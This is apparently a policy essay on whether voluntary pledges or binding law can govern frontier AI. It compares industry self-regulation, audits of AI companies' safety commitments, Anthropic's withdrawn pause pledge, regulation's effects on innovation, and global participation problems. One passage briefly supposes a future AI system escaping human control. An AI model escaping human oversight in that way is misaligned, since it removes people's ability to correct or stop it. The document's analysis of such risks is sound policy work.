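Some of the difference probably comes from the chance of being caught (p) and the penalty (F). The nuclear institute used trained inspectors from the beginning, while Responsible Care relied on companies to report on themselves for more than a decade. A bad rating from the institute could also lead to higher insurance premiums and trouble with the regulator.

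Insurance alone would probably not have been enough. Thomas points out that the industry created the institute after both regulation and insurance had failed to prevent Three Mile Island. Private insurers together offer only $500 million of liability cover for a nuclear plant, while a single commercial aircraft can carry $750 million to $2 billion. Cyber insurers have reduced their customers' risk in recent years, but largely by making them adopt long-standing precautions such as installing software updates promptly. Insurers would find it much harder to judge a new AI model, because the relevant data is secret and soon goes out of date.

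Reactor owners also had less to gain from carelessness. In the 1980s most of them were local monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices, so a careful company didn't lose customers to a careless one. And they shared the consequences of an accident. Another meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, and federal law makes all the owners contribute if damages exceed the private insurance.

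In the two-firm example, suppose the risk of a shared disaster cuts a lone racer's result from 4 to 2.5. If A expects B to hold back, A now does better by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If A expects B to race, it still prefers to race. Each company mainly needs to be sure that the other is keeping its promise, so honest inspections might be enough even without a large penalty.

Frontier AI companies have some interest in one another's safety, because a disaster caused by one of them would probably bring strict rules for all of them. But unlike the old electric utilities, they compete hard for customers, investors and staff. Thomas reports that OpenAI responded to the competition by spending less time on safety tests before releases.

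The evidence that the original Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is fairly strong, because researchers could compare thousands of plants inside and outside the program. The evidence that the nuclear institute worked is weaker and comes mostly from case studies and industry-wide trends. The two programs differed in inspections, penalties and competition, so comparing them can't show which mattered most.

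### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises included safety testing, sharing information about risks, labeling AI-made images and sound, and protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters). The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* stated that the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

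In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

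The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The Forum's guidance may have helped. But its members are also the biggest developers, with the most staff to write safety reports and the most public attention, so they might have scored well without it.

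| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling AI-made images and sound | 92% | Many companies passed because they made no such models; the eight that did averaged 84% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero; OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, at 67% |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government. This fits the idea that companies keep promises that also serve their own interests, but 30 indicators with very different wording are not a good test of it.

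The scores measure public evidence of compliance, not compliance itself. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies themselves had published, so a company with excellent but secret security got a zero. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed description of the defenses could help a thief. Some zeros also went to companies that mostly don't develop their own models and had little to protect.

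Vague wording, by contrast, made some scores too high. One promise was to protect children, and Meta got the point because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The study also has no measurements from before the promises, so it can't show whether companies would have done the same things without signing.

### Later promises and later scores

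Nobody seems to have repeated that scoring, but newer evidence covers other promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those limits. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is a poor result, because publishing a document is one of the easiest promises for a company to keep.

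The 12 companies that did publish safety frameworks are hard to hold to their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents against 65 criteria, many from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the wording was often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. In the two-firm example, a promise this vague keeps p close to zero however many auditors are available.

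In the most recent scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades aren't comparable with the 2023 scores because they cover different companies and much broader questions. The more relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers. Some of the revised pledges let a company relax a safeguard if its competitors don't use a similar one.

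Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action and that several of the graders share its concerns about AI risk. Mistral objected that the index penalizes open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. This is a reasonable complaint about the grades, but it doesn't affect the finding about pause pledges, which readers can check against the companies' own documents.

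### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Anthropic's pledge is the best documented of these because the company explained in detail why it withdrew the pledge. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic pledged to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

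The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, now separated what the company planned to do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it would argue for the industry-wide measures, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It promised to follow them only where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

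The policy describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do useful safety research. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is almost the same reasoning as in the two-firm table, where a company that holds back alone gets 1.

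In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

1. The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
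2. The federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, so Anthropic couldn't count on a law that would bind its rivals too.
3. Some of the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. The think tank RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the world's best government hackers as "currently not possible".

The third reason is the most convincing, since a promise to do the impossible amounts to a promise to stop, and the company might as well discuss that openly. The argument about competitors is a less convincing reason to change the policy. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and much of the point of a firm pledge was to protect against competitive pressure. Anthropic also admits in the policy that careless companies had not yet moved ahead while a careful one stopped, so it gave up the pledge before the pledge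 had required it to pause.

The Future of Life Institute's graders wanted Anthropic to restore the pledge, and one wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments. But he thought withdrawing a promise openly was better than breaking it quietly later, especially just before a release. He is right, but anyone who relied on the promise is no better off.

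The old policy achieved something while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and later laws in California, New York and Europe made developers publish theirs. A voluntary promise can therefore help produce a law even if the company later withdraws the promise.

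The new policy relies more on publicity. Anthropic publishes regular reports on its models' risks, as well as goals that it calls "not hard commitments" and grades itself on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gave January 1, 2027 as the deadline for one goal, which was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. In October 2026 the company announced that it had met this goal. That is a real improvement if the company graded itself fairly, but meeting the goal didn't require Anthropic to hold back a product.

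On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its protection against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

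Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's in September are evidence against the simplest version of the two-firm example, in which a company never holds back alone. Perhaps a six-week delay does a company little harm, or perhaps investors value a reputation for care. The rise in the shares is weak evidence for either explanation, since share prices move for many reasons. A delayed release also sets a company back less than a halt in development. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, which would let a company keep improving its models. Anthropic also chose the delay itself, so it can end it at any time.

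### Do companies act on what outside evaluators find?

Outside evaluators can make violations easier to detect, and the Joint Commitment relies partly on them. But a finding helps only if the company acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the most direct study of whether companies do.

Stephen Casper and three coauthors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation groups had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The researchers then narrowed these down:

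| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Showed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, had no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Companies gave no adequate public response to 86 percent of the significant findings. A response counted as adequate only if the company documented a specific fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Governments didn't do much better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

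The 86 percent figure probably overstates how often companies ignored a problem. A company might fix a flaw without announcing it or crediting the person who found it. Secrecy can be sensible, as when developers of DNA-screening software repaired a weakness before researchers published it. Some findings may also have been too recent for a company to have responded. But outsiders can't tell whether a silent company fixed the flaw, so they can't rely on publicity to punish the companies that did nothing.

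In the two-firm example, evaluators raise p, the chance that someone notices a problem. If nothing happens to the company afterward, F is close to zero, and so is p × F. Better tests alone would not change that. Casper and his coauthors studied how inspectors work in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. A modest version could require a company to answer each serious finding by a deadline and let the evaluator test the fix. This would help even if some answers had to stay confidential.

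### Measuring compliance before and after a law

Audits of the same promises before and after a government gained the power to enforce them would be much better evidence than any of these studies. The auditors would need to see private documents and models, and ask the same questions each time. They should focus on promises that are expensive to keep, such as delaying a release when a safety test fails, because companies may keep the cheap ones whether or not a government can enforce them.

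Researchers could collect some of this evidence when Illinois begins yearly audits in 2028, using developers too small to need an audit as a rough comparison group. But the law's other duties begin a year earlier, and similar laws already apply in California and Europe, so researchers now have almost no way to collect a clean record from before enforcement for the duties in those laws. They could still collect one for promises that no law covers yet, including most promises to slow down or stop, if companies let auditors start before Congress acts.

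Even then, the earlier record might look too good, because companies that expect a law often start to comply before it arrives, or behave well in the hope of avoiding it. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing periods when a law seemed likely with periods when it didn't. If companies kept their expensive promises about as often when no law seemed likely, government enforcement would add little. If they kept many more after enforcement began, and companies the law didn't cover showed no similar change, that would be strong evidence that voluntary promises need government enforcement behind them.

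## Does binding regulation slow innovation?

A law that makes companies keep expensive promises also makes someone pay for them. Opponents of binding law argue that the public pays, because companies invent less. But their usual complaint, that regulation "stifles innovation", covers four different effects:

- Companies bring out fewer new products.
- The same products come out later.
- Inventors work on different things.
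- Large firms gain an advantage over small ones.

A rule can have one of these effects without the others. A month of compulsory safety tests would delay every AI model without necessarily reducing the number of models. Requiring a long annual report might delay nothing at a large company but deter a small one from entering the business.

### French firms with 49 employees

Before 2018, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and follow many other labor rules. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to measure how these rules affected invention. Successful inventions make companies grow, so a company with 49 employees has less reason to invent if growth brings more rules. In data on about 180,000 companies, the share that innovated fell sharply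 just below the threshold.

This dip could mean that firms of that size differ from others in some way unrelated to regulation. To test this, the economists looked at how firms responded when their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Firms generally invented more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below 50 employees.

Aghion and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules acted like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and cut total innovation by about 5.7 percent, which would lower yearly growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The evidence for the dip is strong, but the national estimates depend on the model's assumptions. They also note that they measured only the costs of the rules, and that the rules might still be worth having if people value job security highly.

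Only minor inventions declined; the number of important patents, measured by citations from later patents, didn't fall. A firm that will cross the threshold anyway has a reason to aim for a big success, since a small one would bring all the new rules but little extra profit.

### Apps after Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricted how companies could use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and that the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47 percent.

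The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, so the loss wasn't limited to apps that few people would have missed. The similar falls suggest that developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the value users got from the app market by about a third. This estimate leaves out much of the value of better privacy.

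The figure for departing apps is probably too high. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. On one day in the spring of 2018, well before the law took effect, the store lost more than 116,000 apps. That looks much more like a bulk deletion by Google than thousands of developers withdrawing their apps at once. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of them over the following months.

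The fall in new apps is harder to explain this way, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. In their 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. Still, the law covered anyone who handled Europeans' data, so the researchers had no good group of unaffected apps for comparison. Some of the decline may have come from a general slowdown in a crowded market.

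GDPR also seems to have changed what companies invented, but in the opposite direction from the French labor rules. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, cite research showing that some firms shifted from radical new products to small improvements. The design of the rules could explain the difference. The French rules penalized growth, so a small success wasn't worth the trouble. GDPR made new uses of data more expensive and legally riskier, so improving an existing product was safer. A frontier AI law that applied only above a certain size might therefore have different effects from one that required approval for each new capability.

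### Why the first medical device waits longest

Medical devices provide better evidence on delay, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records how long it takes to approve them. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) used about 30 years of data and found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than later devices of that kind. This implies roughly 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that the extra wait cost at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

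Technically novel medical devices didn't wait much longer for FDA approval than others, but approval times fell considerably once the agency published objective guidelines for a type of device. Much of the delay apparently came from officials and companies not yet knowing what evidence was needed, so unclear rules may slow innovation more than strict ones. Small firms, which are least able to bear a long wait, were also less likely to introduce the first device of a kind.

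Other research supports this. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* finds mixed evidence on whether regulation in general reduces innovation, but much more consistent evidence that regulatory uncertainty does. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* finds that uncertainty about the FDA's approach to nanomedicine slowed the move from research to practical uses, mainly in the newest areas of the field.

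Strict rules can also slow innovation, though. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied cases in which the FDA loosened its requirements for some established types of device but not for others. Companies then produced more and better inventions for the deregulated types, new firms entered, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Small firms gained the most. According to a Cato Institute summary, safety could improve, and similar changes to other moderate-risk devices might be worth up to $55 billion a year. But regulators had years of experience with these devices before they loosened the rules, and they don't have that experience with a new frontier AI model.

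The developer of the first AI model to reach a dangerous level of ability would be in much the same position as the maker of the first device of a new kind. It would wait while officials decided what to test, and its competitors would benefit from those decisions. Publishing the tests in advance would shorten the wait, but AI tests need frequent revision, and a company can't plan around a test that changes every few months. Private rule-writers would have the same problem, and their speed would be less useful if it made the rules less predictable. An AI regulator could reduce the problem by announcing when it will revise its tests and letting a company finish under the version it started with.

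### When rules prompt invention

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more inventive and competitive. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. It has a weak version, in which rules lead to more innovation, and a strong version, in which the innovation is valuable enough to raise productivity.

The weak version has more support. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and found that environmental rules generally increased "green" innovation. This isn't very surprising, since a limit on pollution creates demand for ways to pollute less. But a company could invent a better filter and still invent less overall if it took the engineers from another project.

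Reviews of the strong version give less encouraging results. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of single firms or industries.

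Part of the reason may be that weak firms close and stronger ones take over their business. A country's average productivity can then rise even if no surviving company improves. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* (Lu and Pless, 2025) examines a Chinese environmental rule from the late 1990s. In less polluting industries, productivity rose by 5 percent on average at the regulated firms, partly because some firms closed and partly because others upgraded their technology. Productivity didn't change in more polluting industries. The owners and workers of the firms that closed would probably not consider the rule a success, despite the average gain.

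A safety rule can also expand the market for a product by making buyers less afraid of it. By 1883 Germany, France, Italy and several other European countries had banned American pork, saying it carried the worms that cause trichinosis. Congress passed meat inspection laws in 1890 and 1891, and by the end of 1891 Germany, France and Italy had lifted their bans. Diplomacy also helped, since the United States agreed to let in German sugar without a tariff. French firms generally invented more when their export markets grew, so a rule that opens markets might increase invention as well as sales.

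Similarly, a hospital that can't judge whether an AI model is safe might buy one that had passed a trusted test. *Regulation and Innovation*, a review for Britain's innovation agency (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025), reports that moderate liability rules can encourage innovation by making customers more confident, while very strict ones may deter radical inventions. It also finds that companies tend to respond to broad rules by inventing ways to comply, and to narrow rules by inventing ways around them. A law that applies only above a fixed amount of computing power is narrow in this sense, and gives developers a reason to build equally capable models with slightly less.

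Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah also warn that researchers have mostly studied established industries rather than emerging ones. That is a good reason not to apply any of these percentages directly to AI.

### What compliance costs an AI developer

Estimates of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act vary widely. The European Commission first estimated a maximum of about €10,000 for a high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, or up to 17 percent on top of development costs. Germany's statistical office estimated about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterward, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

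These figures are all forecasts. In November 2025 the Commission said no reliable calculations existed because most of the act did not yet apply, but it found that costs depend heavily on clear guidance. In a survey of companies that had promised to prepare early for the act, a fifth of those that answered expected their costs to be at least 80 percent higher without official technical standards or something similar. Delays by the private bodies that write those standards could therefore raise companies' costs.

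Compliance seems to add little to the cost of developing a frontier model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the strictest rules then under discussion would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the investment in a large general-purpose model. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had some reason to favor a low estimate.

Rinehart (2025), a critic of New York's RAISE Act, also arrived at a fairly small number. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart used an unusual method, asking several AI chatbots to read the bill and estimate the hours. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* reports that the same method gave estimates of 280 to 1,140 hours for a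 proposed federal reporting rule, compared with an official estimate of 333. Rinehart also studied an early version of the New York bill, which required independent audits that the final law does not.

If Rinehart's highest estimate is right and each hour costs $200, the first year would cost about $560,000. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training a current frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars and gives projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. The table compares the $560,000 with budgets of different sizes.

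| Developer's budget | First-year compliance as a share |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 28% |
| $20 million | 2.8% |
| $300 million | 0.19% |
| $2 billion | 0.03% |

Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be less than 2 percent of a $300 million program. The state laws are cheap partly because they require little that large developers don't already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest bills that followed industry practice became law. The low cost of these laws is therefore weak evidence of what a licensing system would cost.

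Waiting for approval would probably cost much more than paperwork. A company that expected to earn $6 billion a year from a new model could lose up to $500 million by releasing it a month late, almost 900 times the compliance cost in the example. The real loss would be smaller, since many customers would keep paying for the older model. But a frontier model may have less than a year before a better one replaces it. A seven-month delay, like the one Stern found for medical devices, could use up most of that time.

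### Could a month cost the United States its lead?

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worries that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by a month. On METR's current trend, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows by about 21 percent a month. That is noticeable, but a month's delay would put a foreign rival ahead only if it were less than a month behind.

The delays also would not accumulate from one model to the next. If every American model had to spend an extra month in testing, the tenth would come out one month late, not ten, because a company could develop its next model while officials tested the finished one. The lead would shrink by about a month once and then stay the same, unless lost sales left the company with less money for its next model.

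Delaying a model's release would harm national power much less than delaying its training. While the public waited, the government could use the model for defense and the company could use it for its own research. If AI soon does most of the work of building better AI, the models inside the companies will matter most, and a rule about public releases wouldn't stop companies from using them. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore much stronger against limits on training, where the effects of a month's delay could compound, than against limits on release.

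Meta's proposal to share partly trained models with the government, which Pielemeier and colleagues describe, would also reduce the delay. Officials could prepare their tests and do most of the work before the model was finished. They would still need to check the final version, because a model can gain abilities late in training.

The United States seems unlikely to lose its lead because of a short, predictable review, but it could if the review had no deadline. An open-ended review might also push customers toward foreign models, so a law that requires approval should set a deadline for officials to decide.

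### Small and open-weight developers

Small companies have better reason to worry about fixed costs, as the 28 percent in the table shows. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen describe a study of 61 countries in which profits fell by an average of 8 percent after GDPR at firms heavily exposed to European markets. Small technology firms lost more than average, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline.

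The $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws avoids most of this problem. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The revenue threshold, like the French one, might make a company with $490 million in revenue hesitate to grow. But few AI companies are near the threshold, and paperwork that costs a fraction of a percent of revenue is a weak reason to stay below it.

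Open-weight developers, even large ones, have a different problem. The EU's code of practice exempts free and open-source models from its transparency chapter unless they pose a systemic risk, according to the think tank interface. For the most capable models, a regulator might reasonably demand more safety evidence before an open-weight release than before the release of a model that its developer can switch off. This would burden open-weight developers more, but for a reason connected to the risk. Applying the same demand to small open models that couldn't do much harm would simply protect large companies from competition.

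Large companies can also use private standards to shut out competitors. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the National Electrical Code, a private standard that many American state and local governments adopt as law. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and these new members helped vote down plastic pipe at a single meeting, 394 to 390. In 1988, after a plastic pipe maker had spent years in court, the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could not claim immunity from antitrust law.

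Google may have had good reasons for removing old apps, but the removal is another example of a company's power over a market. Developers who lost apps had no vote on the rule, and the public couldn't replace the people who wrote it. An AI standards body run by the largest developers could require tests that only its members could afford. Someone comparing public and private rules should therefore count the products that each kind keeps out.

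### Weighing delays against a catastrophe

Average effects on innovation aren't enough to judge whether binding rules on dangerous technologies are worthwhile, because one disaster could do more harm than delaying thousands of products. A study of patents or apps can measure how much innovation a rule prevents in a normal year, but not the benefit of preventing a pandemic.

Suppose a new AI model would help researchers find a cure that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a law delays the model by a month for safety tests. About 8,300 more people die because of the delay. But suppose the tests also reduce the chance that the model helps someone cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The delay is worthwhile if they reduce that chance by one in 1,000, which saves 10,000 lives on average, but it does more harm than good if they reduce it by only one in 10,000, which saves 1,000.

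The answer depends on the probability of a disaster, which nobody knows well. Without some evidence of that probability, a supporter of regulation could justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, and an opponent could dismiss every rule by calling the disaster impossible. Thierer's list of harms for which he would accept limits in advance also includes those that are "highly probable". Many of the worst AI risks are catastrophic but not highly probable, so people who accept his list could still disagree about them.

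A rule's benefit depends on how much it reduces the risk of a disaster, and that reduction may be much smaller than the risk itself. A law that only makes companies publish their plans might barely change the risk. A law could even increase it by moving the most advanced work to a country with weaker safeguards.

Researchers can roughly estimate the risk by asking how many people try to make biological weapons, how much a model improves such a person's chance of success in a controlled trial, and how often the proposed test would catch a model with that ability. Each answer would be uncertain, and multiplying them could give a range whose highest figure is 100 times its lowest. But even a range that wide can show whether some policies are worthwhile. A duty to report incidents delays nothing, so it is worth having even if the risk is tiny. In the example, a one-year delay would lead to 100,000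 deaths, so it would be justified only if it reduced the chance of the pandemic by at least one in 100.

The benefits of AI could also be far larger than average, which is a reason not to rely only on the worst case. But a delayed cure can still help everyone who gets sick after it arrives, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone could correct the mistake. This difference supports accepting some delay for models that could plausibly cause such a disaster, but not for a customer-service chatbot.

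### What the new state laws could reveal

Researchers could measure all four effects before and after the state AI laws start to apply (January 2026 in California, January 2027 in New York and Illinois). They would need to record how many new developers enter the market, how long each finished model waits before release, what kinds of models companies build, and how much investors put into large and small developers.

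A good study would compare developers above and below $500 million in revenue before and after each date. If the laws themselves slow innovation, the larger developers should slow down while the smaller ones don't. If many companies settle just below the revenue line or the computing threshold, the laws are probably affecting how they grow or what they build. Researchers could also compare the dates on which a company releases the same model in Europe and in the United States.

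Researchers should measure each law's effects from the date it passed, because app developers cut back before GDPR took effect, and AI companies may do the same. They would also need to account for changes in interest rates and share prices, which affect investment regardless of the law. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) was uncertain whether a proposed state commission to oversee frontier AI companies would lead them to change their research or investment.

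Data on safety benefits will take longer to arrive. From January 2028, New York's financial regulator must report every year on the incidents that developers disclose, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The European Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029. Very few companies are large enough to face the heaviest duties, so one canceled model could look like a trend. Researchers would therefore need each company's records of when a model was ready, when it was released and what caused any delay.

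## Can the rules reach other countries and firms that refuse to join?

Delaying a dangerous AI model for safety tests prevents little harm if a developer in another country releases a similar model untested. Laws, company pledges and scientific norms all have this problem, since each covers only some of the people who could cause harm. The people left out matter more for some kinds of danger than for others.

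### How many participants are enough?

The economist Scott Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, sorted global problems by whose help they require. One country could deflect an asteroid on everyone's behalf, but nobody can eradicate polio unless every country with the virus succeeds. Most dangers from new technologies resemble one of the problems in this table:

| Kind of problem | Example | Effect of one country staying out |
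|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting carbon emissions | The others achieve somewhat less |
| Weakest link | Eradicating polio | The others can fail completely |
| Mutual restraint | Ending nuclear tests | That country can do the harm by itself |

How well rules on engineered pathogens work without full participation depends on whether someone releases one by accident or on purpose. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1 percent chance per year of letting a dangerous microbe escape. The chance of at least one escape is about 9.6 percent. If nine of them adopt precautions that cut their own risk to 0.1 percent, the total falls to about 1.9 percent, even though the tenth has changed nothing. A voluntary agreement can therefore greatly reduce the risk of accidents. It does much less to stop a terrorist, who can look for the one DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders. Avoiding harm from mirror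 life requires restraint from everyone, because a single laboratory could do irreversible damage.

Frontier AI poses several kinds of danger, and they require different levels of participation. For everyday harms such as fraud, total effort matters most, so a club of the largest developers is useful even if a few small ones stay out. Help with biological weapons is a weakest-link problem, since an attacker will prefer the capable model with the poorest safeguards. If some future system would escape human control, everyone able to build it has to hold back.

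Even then, a club could gain time. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If every American developer stopped, Chinese developers would need roughly seven months to catch up at their current pace. In a November 2026 report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairmen of two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If they are right, an American pause would slow Chinese companies too, and catching up might take them longer. But a pause couldn't replace an agreement for long. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that isolated pauses nobody could verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort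 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Solar geoengineering with no government in charge

Countries need to show restraint with solar geoengineering because a single country could afford to do it alone. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that spraying particles from high-flying aircraft would cost about $2.25 billion a year over the first 15 years. Temperatures could start to fall within months, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026). But the cooling would be uneven, and climate models give different results on whether some regions would get more rain or less. A country that liked the results at home could keep spraying even if a neighbor's harvests failed. The economist Martin Weitzman called such a country a "free driver".

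A private company acted before any government did. In 2022 Luke Iseman, the founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide over Baja California without asking Mexico's permission. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to Nevada. It sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, and the company had only 13 months of cash left in December 2026, as Kloosterman (2026) reported in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

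Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). At the price Smith and Wagner give, that money would pay for about 12 days of spraying, so Stardust can't cool the planet unless someone much richer hires it. But it might own the best particles by the time a government wants to use them. The Daily Tribune's *Chilling effect* (2026) reports that scientists worry about disrupted weather and the profit motive.

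No treaty clearly stops either company:

- A 1977 convention bans changing the environment as a weapon but permits peaceful uses.
- In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold off on geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. Their decision isn't binding and makes an exception for small studies, and the United States never joined the convention.
- The Montreal Protocol restricts listed chemicals. Sulfur dioxide isn't on the list, although the particles it forms can speed up the destruction of ozone.

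American federal law requires people to report attempts to modify the weather, but they don't need permission. Some states are stricter, and Florida made such attempts a crime in 2025. But a company can respond to a local ban by moving, as Mexico's experience shows.

Talks on geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly have failed twice. In 2019 the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed Switzerland's proposal for an assessment of the technology. In 2024 Switzerland proposed a group of experts, but withdrew the proposal because governments couldn't agree. African countries were among those that wanted the assembly to discourage any use of geoengineering.

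As of December 2026, governments still hadn't decided whether anyone should use solar geoengineering. Heatmap News reported in *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) that researchers, advocates and funders had discussed it behind closed doors. Kushnir argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. Governments would also need such tools to enforce a limit. But if the companies that sell the particles also supplied the measurements, they would be helping to judge their own product.

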